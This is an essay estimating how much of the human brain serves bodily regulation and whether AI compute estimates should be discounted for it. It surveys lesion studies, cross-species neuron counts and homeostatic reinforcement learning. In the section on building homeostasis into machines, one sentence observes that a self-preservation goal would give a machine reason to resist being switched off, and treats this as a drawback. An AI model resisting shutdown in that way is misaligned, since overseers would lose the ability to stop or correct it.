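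The lower brainstem may still do some anticipating. Ly, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Cellular coding of ingestion in the caudal brainstem*, recorded cells in the nucleus of the solitary tract while animals ate or received food directly into the stomach. With food put directly into the stomach, most cells became steadily more active over many minutes as the total amount increased. When the animals ate the same food, most cells responded within seconds of it touching the mouth, long before the gut could have absorbed it. These animals had intact forebrains, though, so the recordings don't show what the brainstem could do alone.

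Animals that lose only the cortex are far more capable. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker reviews experiments on decorticate rats, which keep the hypothalamus, the thalamus and the basal ganglia. After the rats recover from surgery, a casual observer watching them in an ordinary cage would notice nothing wrong. They eat, swim, play, defend themselves and mate. Females that lost the cortex soon after birth can raise pups. Decorticate rats also do as well as intact rats on several learning tests, and cats that lost the cortex in infancy can learn to use a visual cue to choose which arm of a maze to enter.

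These animals retain a good deal of both regulation and cognition, so they aren't a clear example of regulation without cognition. The comparison suggests that animals need structures above the cut to find food and water, but can do so without the cortex, at least in a cage.

Such comparisons can mislead because losing a region can disrupt the regions that remain, so an animal may lose an ability that the missing tissue never provided. Grill and Norgren's second study included ten "thalamic" rats, which had lost the cortex and basal ganglia but kept the thalamus. They climbed and explored objects much as intact rats do, but they rejected every taste as if it were bitter and groomed less effectively than the decerebrate rats, which had even less brain left.

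### Children with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, a stroke or other injury before birth destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem and cerebellum are often intact, and some patches of cortex usually remain, although they may not work.

Merker argues that these children are conscious. He joined an online group for their families, read more than 26,000 of its messages, and spent a week with five of the families, whose children were aged ten months to five years. The children smiled, laughed and cried in response to events around them. They preferred familiar people, toys and tunes, and some apparently came to expect them at particular points in their daily routines. A few had learned to press a switch that turned on a favourite toy. Merker also cites a 1999 report by Shewmon and colleagues, who examined four children with the condition and judged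 all four conscious.

Parents who know a child well may notice responses that a doctor would miss, but they may also read too much into the child's behavior. Merker also selected about 1,200 informative messages from the 26,000. The psychologist Anton Coenen made a different objection in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?* (2007). He accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake, but distinguishes being awake from having conscious experiences.

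For a compute estimate, the children's abilities matter more than their experiences. They can recognise, prefer and learn simple associations, but nothing in these accounts resembles writing code or reviewing a paper. Their bodily regulation is also abnormal. Many have trouble controlling their temperature, food can come back up and enter their lungs, and many die young. Those who live for years or decades do so because carers feed them, move them and manage their medicines.

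Adults who lose most of the cortex usually fare worse than children who never had one, and typically end up in a vegetative state, like the unresponsive patients in Stender's study. They are the closest case to regulation without cognition, but they keep only the routine control of their organs, and nurses do everything that requires behaviour. Merker notes that a large injury to an adult's cortex also disrupts brainstem circuits that had relied on its signals, which may explain why adults lose more than these children. So these patients don't show exactly what the cortex contributes.

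### Thinking with less information from the body

The opposite case would be a person who thinks normally while their brain hardly senses or controls the body. Nobody fits that description completely, but several conditions partly fit it.

Pure autonomic failure damages the nerves that automatically control the organs. According to Coon's patient guide, *Pure Autonomic Failure*, people with the condition may sweat less, become constipated and have a fall in blood pressure when they stand up. Their hearts also don't race normally when they are frightened. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) compared patients with healthy people on tests of decision-making, recognising facial expressions and working out what others think. The patients did equally well on all of these. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions to people, and the researchers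 thought that result needed confirming.

However, when 14 patients took a more comprehensive set of cognitive tests, six had some impairment, most often in attention, speed or executive function (the control of one's own thinking). The most likely cause is low blood pressure, which can reduce blood flow to the brain. If so, poor regulation impairs these patients' thinking, but the regulation isn't part of the thinking. The researchers who tested them also said the missing bodily responses might contribute directly to the impairment.

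The condition may also affect the brain itself. Trujillo, O'Rourke and colleagues (2025), in *Central Involvement in Pure Autonomic Failure*, report signs of this from two kinds of scan, so some of the cognitive problems could come from disease in the brain rather than from the loss of signals to the organs.

A spinal cord injury high in the neck cuts off most sensation from the body and most voluntary movement. It also disconnects the brain from the sympathetic nerves, which narrow the blood vessels. Many people keep their intellect after such an injury, but cognition is worse on average. *Research progress of intestinal microbiota on cognitive dysfunction after spinal cord injury* describes a comparison in which 150 patients scored significantly lower than 45 healthy adults, and a review in which 38 of 70 studies found some impairment. According to *The Sir Ludwig Guttmann lecture 2023*,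 the odds of cognitive impairment a year after the injury are about 18 times higher than for other people. Attention and executive function suffer most, and language and perception least.

We can't attribute all of this to the missing signals. A fall or car crash that breaks someone's neck often injures the brain as well, as *The Relationship between Cognitive Performance and Quality of Life in Elite Athletes* notes. Pain, poor sleep, medication and unstable blood pressure can also lower scores. And the brain still receives signals from the organs through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord, and through hormones in the blood.

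Before effective drugs for stomach ulcers became available, surgeons also often cut the vagus nerve near the stomach to reduce acid. The operation never became known for damaging people's intellect, but this is weak evidence, because few patients took careful cognitive tests and the operation left the nerve's branches to the heart intact.

A more basic limitation of all these conditions as evidence about a discount is that they reduce the signals between the brain and the body but leave most of the brain's regulatory circuits in place and active. *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001) found that patients with pure autonomic failure differed from healthy people in pons activity whatever task they were doing, and in cingulate and medial parietal activity in some situations. The brain seems to adjust to a body that doesn't respond and to keep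 computing about it. These patients therefore show that a person can think well with poor feedback from the body, but not that an engineer could delete the circuits that handle that feedback.

### People who have lost both insulae

Damage to the insula is a better test, because it removes tissue. The insula is the main area of the cortex for sensing the inside of the body, and some neuroscientists have proposed that all human feelings depend on it.

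Damasio, Damasio and Tranel (2013), in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, examined one patient who had lost both insulae to herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. They report that every aspect of feeling was intact. They suggest that the brainstem produces basic feelings and that the cortex mainly connects these feelings with decisions and imagination.

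The same disease damaged the brain of a man called Roger in 1980, when he was 28. He lost nearly all of both insulae, much of the anterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex, and the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides. The brainstem and hypothalamus largely survived (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012, *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*).

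| Ability | Roger's result (the average is 100) |
|---|---|
| Overall IQ, 1999 | 106 |
| Working memory | 108 |
| Mathematical calculation, 2007 | 112 |
| Forming new memories | 57 |

His speech, attention and reasoning are also mostly normal, and he bowls in a weekly league. Philippi and colleagues used tests such as recognising himself in a mirror, and found that his core sense of himself as a person, separate from others and in control of his own actions, is intact. He still feels pain, according to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*. His severe amnesia is expected, because the hippocampus is central to memory.

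Roger clearly can't regulate his eating. Unless someone supervises him, he eats until he vomits and shows no sign of feeling full. Since his IQ is normal, this looks like half of a double dissociation, although the overeating may be partly a memory problem because he can't remember how much he has eaten. He also can't live independently, and his carers make many of the decisions that would otherwise reveal his impairments.

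Two men are too few to show what most people could do without an insula. Roger has small patches of insula left on one side, and his brain had 19 years to adapt before he took the 1999 IQ test. Still, his scores count strongly against the idea that working memory, calculation or reasoning needs the whole insula.

Studies of less extensive damage suggest that the insula has a more specific role. *Anterior insular cortex plays a critical role in interoceptive attention* tested six men who had lost part of one insula to tumour surgery, and concluded that the front of the insula is critical for paying attention to signals from the body. All six passed a general screening test of cognition, although such tests detect only fairly serious problems. *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion* found that insula damage made people less sensitive to other people's emotions.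 One of the patients had normal memory and intelligence but kept repeating a rule after it had stopped working. He had also lost part of his prefrontal cortex, so the insula damage may not be the cause. Reading other people's emotions is a cognitive task by most definitions, so an engineer who left out the insula might build a system that was worse at it, even if IQ scores stayed the same.

### Do decisions need the body?

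Antonio Damasio, who helped study the patient without insulae, is better known for his somatic marker hypothesis, which suggests instead that cognition is hard to separate from regulation. It holds that when we consider a risky option, the body reacts with something like a "gut feeling", and the brain uses this reaction to help choose.

The evidence came from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They have normal intelligence and memory but make disastrous choices in their daily lives. Damasio and his colleagues designed the Iowa gambling task to measure the problem. As *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes it, players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay an average of $100 a card and the other two pay $50, but all of them also contain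 penalties. The average results for ten cards are:

| Decks | Winnings | Penalties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Someone who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500 on average, more than the starting stake. Healthy players gradually move to C and D, and they begin to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad decks and don't sweat beforehand.

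That pattern fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The sweating could be a by-product of a judgement the brain has already made. Critics also proposed that the patients struggle to abandon decks that looked good at first, which would be a problem with changing a learned preference rather than with sensing the body. Defenders reply that some patients choose badly even after they have worked out which decks lose money.

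If the body's reaction were necessary, people who lack it should fail, but the patients with pure autonomic failure did not. In *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, North and O'Carroll compared healthy people with patients whose spinal cords were, in function, completely severed at the sixth neck vertebra, and they also found no impairment. *Cross-species comparison of rodent and human decision-making in the Iowa Gambling Task* mentions only one earlier study of the question in people with neck injuries.

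Damasio's theory can accommodate these results. An experienced brain may be able to simulate the body's reaction without waiting for it, through what he calls an "as if" loop. People who lost bodily feedback in middle age had decades beforehand to learn what the reactions feel like. This is plausible, but it makes the theory much harder to refute and gives up the claim that the decision depends on signals from the body at that moment. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* goes further and describes the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions as "rather overwhelming".

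*Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, by the philosophers Stefan Linquist and Jordan Bartol, describes research on the frontal patients as suggesting that emotions are important for practical decisions, and treats Damasio's hypothesis as a proposed mechanism for this. People often conflate these two claims, but the first can be true even if the second is false. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex does seem to be necessary for good decisions, so an engineer would have to keep it even though it also influences the organs, but she could probably leave out the signal from the body.

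### Support and computation

Small injuries to the brainstem can disrupt regulation and cognition together. In the late 1940s, Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun found that stimulating clusters of cells in the pons and midbrain activated the entire cortex. Damage to these clusters could leave animals drowsy or comatose. By contrast, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed large pieces of cortex from epileptic patients under local anaesthetic, and they stayed awake and kept talking to him. Merker reports that Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper drew on 750 such operations.

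A brain therefore needs its arousal system to think, but this doesn't make arousal part of bodily regulation. Philippi and colleagues note that the brainstem clusters that sense the body, including the nucleus of the solitary tract, are not the ones neurologists have traditionally associated with wakefulness. The two groups are close together, so a single stroke can easily damage both.

Damage to the hypothalamus can affect more than bodily regulation. Rats with injuries to its outer part may stop eating and drinking and become generally unresponsive, partly because the injury also cuts dopamine fibres that pass through it. The mammillary bodies, at the back of the hypothalamus, exchange signals with the memory system, and people who lose them can develop amnesia. If we estimate the share of the brain dedicated to regulation by weighing the whole hypothalamus, we therefore include some tissue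 that contributes directly to memory.

One way to tell support from computation is to ask whether a constant input would work as well. Oxygen is support because the brain needs it to multiply two numbers, but it carries no information about the answer. Much of arousal may be similar. Moruzzi and Magoun activated the cortex with an electric current that carried no information about what the animal was seeing or doing. A constant input could not replace memory signals, because they have to vary with what the person is remembering.

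A machine would have to reproduce the computation that is part of cognition, but only the effect of whatever supports it. A power supply and, where a fixed level of alertness is good enough, a constant setting could provide that effect. In the invented brain with 1,000 neurons, the engineer had to keep five regulatory neurons because they kept the others alert. If a constant could replace them, she could delete them too, and the removable share would rise from 5.3 to 5.8 per cent. She might lose some performance on tasks that require alertness to vary, such as watching for a rare signal, and would then have to add back whatever calculates the right level.

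## Do larger bodies need larger brains?

We can also estimate how much of the brain regulates the body by comparing species, which doesn't require deciding what each brain region does. An elephant has far more tissue than a mouse to supply with blood and keep at the right temperature. If regulating a body takes computation in proportion to its size, large animals should need large brains for that reason alone. We could then use the brains of other animals our size to estimate how much of the human brain regulates the body.

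The capybara, a South American rodent weighing roughly 50 kg, suggests that the share is small. Herculano-Houzel reports that its brain weighs 75 grams and has 1.6 billion neurons, which is 5 per cent of the mass of a human brain and 2 per cent of its neurons. This brain is enough to run a body not much smaller than ours, and also to let the animal swim, find food and live in a group.

### How brains grow with bodies

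Biologists usually describe the relationship between brain and body size with a power law:

E = kM^a

Here E is brain mass, M is body mass, k is a constant that differs between groups of animals, and the exponent a sets how fast brain mass increases with body mass. If a were 1, an animal twice as heavy would have a brain twice as heavy.

*Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) describes a long dispute over whether the exponent relating brain mass to body mass is 0.67 or 0.75. An exponent of 0.67 would make sense if brain size followed the body's surface area, which grows more slowly than its mass, and 0.75 would make sense if it followed the brain's energy needs. Doubling a body's mass would increase brain mass by 59 per cent with the first exponent and 68 per cent with the second.

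Venditti and his colleagues think both values are wrong, because the exponent itself changes with size. They fitted a curve to data from 1,504 species of mammal:

log E = log k + a log M − 0.019 (log M)²

The last term bends the line downwards, so brain mass rises about 44 per cent less steeply with body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. This single curve fits better than a separate straight line for each order (a large group such as the rodents or the primates). The researchers found a similar curve in 1,182 species of bird. They don't know what causes it. Metabolic rate helps to predict brain size, but the curve remained when they added metabolic rate to the model, and when they added a measure of how efficiently each brain is connected. A 2025 paper, *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, accepts the curve and credits it with resolving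 several old puzzles.

On any of these accounts, brain mass increases more slowly than body mass across species, which counts against the idea that regulation takes computation in proportion to body mass. There is also good reason to expect this, because the equation for the blood pressure reflex takes the same arithmetic in an elephant as in a mouse. The elephant's brain also has fewer heartbeats to adjust, about 30 a minute compared with several hundred in a mouse.

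### Jerison's extra neurons

In 1973 the psychologist Harry Jerison proposed dividing a brain into a part that body size explains and a surplus of "extra neurons" available for intelligence. His best-known measure, the encephalization quotient (EQ), compares an animal's brain with the average for a mammal of the same mass. With both masses in grams, the formula is:

EQ = E / (0.12 × M^(2/3))

For a person who weighs 70 kg, the expected brain mass is 0.12 × 70,000^(2/3), or 204 grams. An actual brain of 1,509 grams gives an EQ of 7.4, which is within Jerison's range of 7 to 8 for humans. If body size explains the expected 204 grams and nothing more, the body-related share is:

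204 / 1,509 = 13.5 per cent

If our 86 billion neurons were spread evenly through the brain, about 12 billion would be for the body and 74 billion would be extra. They aren't spread evenly, so this is only a rough illustration.

The result depends heavily on which animals are used to calculate the average. Compared only with anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes), humans have an EQ of just over 3. Herculano-Houzel compared humans with primates other than great apes and found that our brains are within 10 per cent of the expected size. Comparison with more distantly related animals can give a much larger ratio. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* reports that mammals' brains are on average about eight times as large as expected for reptiles of the same body mass.

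| Animals used for comparison | Expected brain mass at 70 kg | Share of the human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Reptiles | about 25 g | 2% |
| Mammals in general | 204 g | 13.5% |
| Monkeys and apes | just under 500 g | about a third |
| Primates without the great apes | close to the actual mass | about 90% or more |

A line fitted to monkeys counts most of the brain as "explained" by the body because monkeys all have large brains for their size, not because our bodies need more regulation. The 13.5 per cent figure, which is based on the average mammal, includes a good deal of cognition, because mammals use their brains to see, remember and find food. The reptile figure leaves out some of the regulation our bodies need, because reptiles have a slower metabolism and mostly don't generate their own heat.

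Gorillas can weigh more than humans, but their brains are about a third the size of ours. A body as large as a human's therefore can't require more than about a third of a human brain, and it probably requires less, because gorillas use their brains for much more than staying alive.

*A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* describes the idea behind the EQ, which is that a larger brain-to-body ratio frees up tissue for demanding mental work. It also gives a well-known counterexample: capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas but perform worse on cognitive tests. Counting extra neurons partly avoids this objection because it measures the surplus itself rather than a ratio. An animal with a 20-gram brain and one with a 400-gram brain could both have an EQ of 2, but the first would have 10 grams to spare and the second 200.

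### Neurons grow more slowly than bodies

Jerison had to work mainly with brain mass, and later counts show that mass is a poor guide to the number of neurons. A capuchin weighs only a few kilograms, and its 52-gram brain is lighter than a capybara's. But the capuchin's brain has 3.7 billion neurons, more than twice as many as the capybara's.

The relationship between body mass and the number of neurons also differs between groups. According to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, the number of neurons grows with body mass to the power 0.49 in carnivorans (dogs, cats, bears and their relatives) and 0.78 in primates. Doubling body mass therefore goes with about 40 per cent more neurons in carnivorans and about 70 per cent more in primates. In carnivorans, the number of neurons in the cortex wasn't reliably related to body mass. If the body's needs determined the number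 of neurons, one would expect carnivorans and primates to differ less.

Neurons that connect directly to the body are a better test, and their numbers grow very slowly with body size. *What Determines Motor Neuron Number?* (Watson, Provis and Herculano-Houzel, 2012) examines the neurons that control the facial muscles in 22 species of marsupial. Their number grew with body mass to the power 0.184, so doubling body mass added only 14 per cent, and an animal 1,000 times as heavy as another would have about 3.6 times as many. Each neuron probably controls more muscle in a larger animal.

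The spinal cord grows somewhat faster. *Cellular Scaling Rules for Primate Spinal Cords* (Burish, Peebles and colleagues, 2010) found that, across eight primate species, the number of neurons in the cord increases with body mass to the power of about one third, roughly in line with body length. Doubling body mass therefore adds about 26 per cent. The number of neurons in the brain increases with the number in the cord to the power of 1.7, so a primate with ten times as many spinal neurons would have about 50 times as many brain neurons. Most of those additional brain neurons must do something other than connect to a larger body.

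The one-third rule may predict too few neurons for the human spinal cord. *The Cellular Composition and Glia–Neuron Ratio in the Spinal Cord* (Bahney and von Bartheld, 2018) reports 197 to 222 million neurons in the human cord and 28 to 69 million in a macaque monkey's. The human cord therefore has three to eight times as many neurons, in a body perhaps 10 to 15 times as heavy, while the rule predicts a little over twice as many. These counts show how slowly the body's demands on the nervous system can grow, but they don't directly measure the regulation of organs, because spinal neurons deal largely with movement and touch.

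Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, disagree, arguing that neuron numbers do reflect the demands of larger bodies. In their analysis, body size explains 78 to 82 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers among mammals, and around 90 per cent among primates. They also point to southern elephant seals, whose males are much larger than the females. The males' brains weigh 1,431 grams on average, and the females' 899 grams.

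These correlations are strong, but they don't show how many neurons a body needs. The number of facial neurons in marsupials also correlates strongly with body mass, even though it rises by only 14 per cent when body mass doubles. Larger animals may also have more neurons because they can get enough food to support a larger brain, or because they live longer and have more use for learning. Caspar and colleagues suggest that the demands may come from the senses and movement, in which case little of the increase would go to regulating digestion or blood pressure. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that body-related demands played a limited role in the growth of primate brains but may explain most of the variation in some other groups.

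### Elephants and whales

If large bodies needed many neurons, the effect should be clearest in the largest animals. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014) counted the neurons of an African elephant. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, 2025) did the same for a northern minke whale, a species that weighs 6.8 tonnes on average. Both teams dissolved the brain to count its neurons, the same method that produced the human figures.

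| Neurons (billions) | Human | African elephant | Minke whale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 16.3 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Cerebellum | 69.0 | 250.7 | 54.2 |
| Rest of the brain | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Total | 86 | 257 | 57 |
| Cerebellar neurons per cortical neuron | 4.2 | 45 | 17 |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5 per cent of them are in its cerebellum. Most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for every one in the cortex. At that ratio, the elephant would have about 23 billion cerebellar neurons, leaving well over 200 billion unexplained.

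The researchers considered two explanations for the elephant's high ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons. The first was that the cerebellum helps to produce or interpret infrasound, the calls too low for people to hear that elephants use to communicate. But bats that navigate by echoes also have unusual voices and relatively large cerebella, and their ratio is normal. The researchers therefore preferred the second explanation, the trunk, which has a very sensitive tip and no bones or joints to limit how it bends. Controlling it may take an enormous amount of processing. This is plausible but untested, and it can't explain every high ratio, because the minke whale has one and has no trunk. The whale study suggests that sound might matter in that species. Under either explanation, the extra neurons would serve movement or the senses, not the regulation of organs.

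In the rest of the brain, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, the elephant has about as many neurons as we do. The whale has an eighth as many, in a body nearly 100 times as heavy as ours. Its medulla has only 5.7 million neurons, compared with the elephant's 81 million, although both animals have to breathe, digest and control blood pressure in a huge body. The whale researchers suggest that the whale has so few neurons in the rest of the brain because it lacks limbs. If so, many of the neurons in this part of other mammals' brains are used for movement.

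Each study examined half of one animal's brain and doubled the result. The whale's neurons are also large, with only about 400 per milligram in the rest of the brain, so each may do more work than a human neuron there. This part of the brain weighs 216 grams in the whale and 565 grams in the elephant, compared with 118 grams in humans. A large body may therefore need larger neurons with longer axons, but not many more neurons.

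### Counting neurons in small animals

A complete wiring diagram, or connectome, lets researchers count the neurons that connect to particular organs. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and 20 of them, nearly 7 per cent, belong to its pharynx, the muscular pump that takes in food. An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, but only dozens of them, less than 0.1 per cent, release hormones. Other neurons run from the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, to the gut and reproductive organs.

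The two percentages aren't comparable, since one covers feeding muscles and the other hormones. Both count only the last cells in the chain, not the neurons that influence them, so each is a lower bound on the share of neurons involved. The worm's high figure is probably a poor guide to humans, because an organ needs at least a few neurons however small the nervous system is, and a few neurons are a large fraction of the worm's 302.

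### How much brain a human body requires

The whale study includes formulas for the number of neurons that a typical mammal other than a primate has at a given body mass. For the rest of the brain, with body mass in grams, the formula for a 70 kg animal gives:

e^14.847 × 70,000^0.299 ≈ 79 million neurons

The formulas for the cortex and cerebellum complete the comparison:

| Part of the brain | Typical non-primate mammal of 70 kg (billions of neurons) | Human (billions of neurons) | Share of the human number |
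|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | 0.48 | 16.3 | 3% |
| Cerebellum | 3.4 | 69.0 | 5% |
| Rest of the brain | 0.08 | 0.69 | 11% |
| Total | 4.0 | 86 | 5% |

Similar formulas for mass give a brain of about 125 grams, or 8 per cent of ours. The share by mass may be the better guide to computation, since these animals' neurons are larger than ours on average and probably have more synapses each.

Another estimate starts from the human brain. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, used neurons in the rest of the brain as a stand-in for those that deal with the body. They proposed that early mammals had about two neurons in the cortex and eight in the cerebellum for every neuron in the rest of the brain, roughly as rodents do today. People have 24 in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum. If a body requires only the early ratio, our 690 million neurons in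 the rest of the brain would need about 6.9 billion in the cortex and cerebellum, for a total of 7.6 billion, or 9 per cent of the brain's neurons. This estimate is generous, because much of the rest of the brain doesn't regulate the body, and the whale manages with far fewer neurons in its cortex and cerebellum than this ratio would require.

A body of human size therefore seems to require no more than about 5 to 10 per cent of a human brain, whether by neurons or by mass. A capybara has only 2 per cent as many neurons as a human. These figures cover everything the animal's brain does, including seeing, moving and remembering where food is, so regulating the organs must require less. The human heart, gut and kidneys don't seem much harder to control than a capybara's, although standing upright makes blood pressure somewhat harder to regulate.

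Some of the human cortex may still serve the body in ways that a capybara survives without. With 16 billion cortical neurons, a person can prepare for next winter's food shortage or avoid a food that made them ill years ago. Comparisons between species can't show how much of the cortex is used this way.

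## Should compute estimates be discounted, and by how much?

AI systems that have no heart, gut or hormones to control now do some of the hardest intellectual work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein reports that four checks of his own found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

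Alpöge, who has a body, took part in that work. A second result depends less on a human partner. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model discovered a new algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true-or-false values can satisfy a long list of conditions with three variables in each. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly, so the hypothesis is false.

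Fans, pumps and simple controllers keep the computers that run Claude at a workable temperature, and the model plays no part in this while it does mathematics. So at least some very demanding cognition can run without regulating a body. We can't infer from this how much computation a brain would save if it didn't regulate a body, because Claude isn't a brain with its regulatory parts removed.

### What the mathematics leaves open

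Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, warns that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so we could end up with AI that solves the toughest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. Carlsmith's standard is enough computation for any cognitive task a person can do, so mathematics alone doesn't meet it. But a bad wedding plan would be evidence that thinking needs a body only if the lack of a body caused the failure. The cause could instead be that wedding plans are much harder to check than proofs, which makes it harder to train a system to produce good ones.

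Another reply is that these models learned from text written by people with bodies. Human bodies may have been necessary for the text to exist, but that matters less for how much computation a model needs when it runs. The reply is stronger against proposals to train a system with no human data, since that system might need some substitute for what people learn through their bodies.

Neither result required physical skill, so that has to be considered separately. Carlsmith accepts that many tasks need more than a brain, and for those he counts only the computation that would replicate the brain's part. His estimate for surgery would therefore include the control of the surgeon's fingers, but not necessarily of her digestion.

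The reply about goals is the most interesting of these, because it has led researchers to build artificial versions of homeostasis.

### Building homeostasis into machines

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking "whose goals?" They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should aim to preserve itself, as living things do. A machine that had to keep its internal state within safe limits might gain a source of motivation and a new way to evaluate its behaviour. They propose building such machines partly from soft materials.

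Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had already worked out how bodily needs could supply goals mathematically. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The designer normally decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin calculate it from the state of the body instead. They first define a quantity called drive, which measures how far the body is from its ideal state. In the simplest version this is an ordinary distance:

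drive = √[(ideal water − water)² + (ideal temperature − temperature)² + …]

reward = drive before an action − drive after it

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 units too cold. Its drive is √(3² + 4²), or 5. If it drinks 3 units of water, its drive falls to 4, and the reward is the size of that drop, 1. If the animal had been warm enough, the same drink would have cut its drive from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. If it had been neither thirsty nor cold, the drink would have raised its drive from 0 to 3, for a reward of −3. Water therefore has no fixed value, and being cold makes a drink less rewarding to a thirsty animal. With some other exponents in the formula, a drink also becomes more rewarding the thirstier the animal is.

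Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal seeking these rewards will also keep its body as stable as possible, as long as it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Let γ be a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the value of each successive step by a further factor of γ. For a path that ends at the ideal state, the rewards then add up to:

total reward = drive at the start − (1 − γ) × total drive along the way

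Because the animal can't change its starting drive, it can get more reward only by reducing its drive along the way. If γ were 1, the last term would vanish and every path between the same two states would give the same total reward, including one that nearly killed the animal.

The method can also produce anticipation. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, just after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the temperature drop gradually disappeared. When the cue came without the injection on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to compensate in advance. A simulated agent that could either start a warming response or do nothing learned the same behaviour.

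In the simulation, a general learning method produced anticipation from a short formula. This matters for a discount because anticipation looked like the part of regulation most likely to need a lot of computation. With ten bodily variables, one drive calculation takes about 30 operations: ten subtractions, ten squares, nine additions and a square root. At 100 calculations a second, that is about 3,000 FLOP/s, a negligible part of a budget of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The learning takes far more, but a system that learned chess would need it too. However, the simulated agent had only two actions, and a real animal has to estimate its internal state from noisy signals before calculating its drive.

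Later researchers have applied the idea to harder problems. According to *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), it now works on real robots and with deep neural networks that take in images and control many joints. In simulations, agents that needed food learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a poor internal state also makes it harder for an agent to look after itself, as in a sick animal.

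Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, would keep the designer's goal and subtract a penalty when the machine's internal state leaves its safe range:

reward = task reward − λ × internal penalty

λ sets how much the internal state matters. The variables might include battery charge, strain on the motors, heat, or the machine's uncertainty about its own predictions. Candia-Rivera concedes that the penalty adds to the computational load, but argues that the overlap makes a system more robust and gives it extra feedback on its decisions.

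These proposals could improve robots, but none of them shows that a machine needs homeostasis to think. Candia-Rivera himself writes that artificial agents typically rely on objectives from outside. Claude worked towards objectives that people had set, and the proofs are still valid. A goal of self-preservation would also have a serious drawback, because it would give a machine a reason to resist being switched off. If a machine did need such a goal, an engineer could add back a few internal variables with very little extra computation.

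Goals may also matter more during training than afterwards. A system needs rewards while it learns, but engineers can often remove the part that calculates them once training ends. An estimate of the computation needed to run a machine might therefore leave out some of the brain's steering circuitry that an estimate for training it would have to include.

### The arithmetic of a discount

If F is a compute estimate and s is the removable share, the discounted estimate is:

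F × (1 − s)

The estimate falls by log₁₀(1 / (1 − s)) orders of magnitude. To convert this into time, we need to know how fast the computation available for AI is growing. If it grows by a factor of g each year, the discount brings forward the date at which it reaches the estimate by:

years = log(1 / (1 − s)) / log(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. For a removable share of 10 per cent, the formula gives log(1.11) / log(5) = 0.065 years, or 24 days.

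| Removable share | What one would have to assume | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s becomes | Fall in orders of magnitude | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Every neuron outside the cortex and cerebellum serves only the body, and all neurons compute equally | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 0.003 | 2 days |
| 10% | Everything that the brain of a typical mammal of our size does is for the body | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 0.05 | 24 days |
| 50% | Half of the brain's computation is about the body, and an engineer could remove all of it | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.30 | 5 months |
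| 80% | A machine without a body needs no cerebellum, and all neurons compute equally | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.70 | 1 year |
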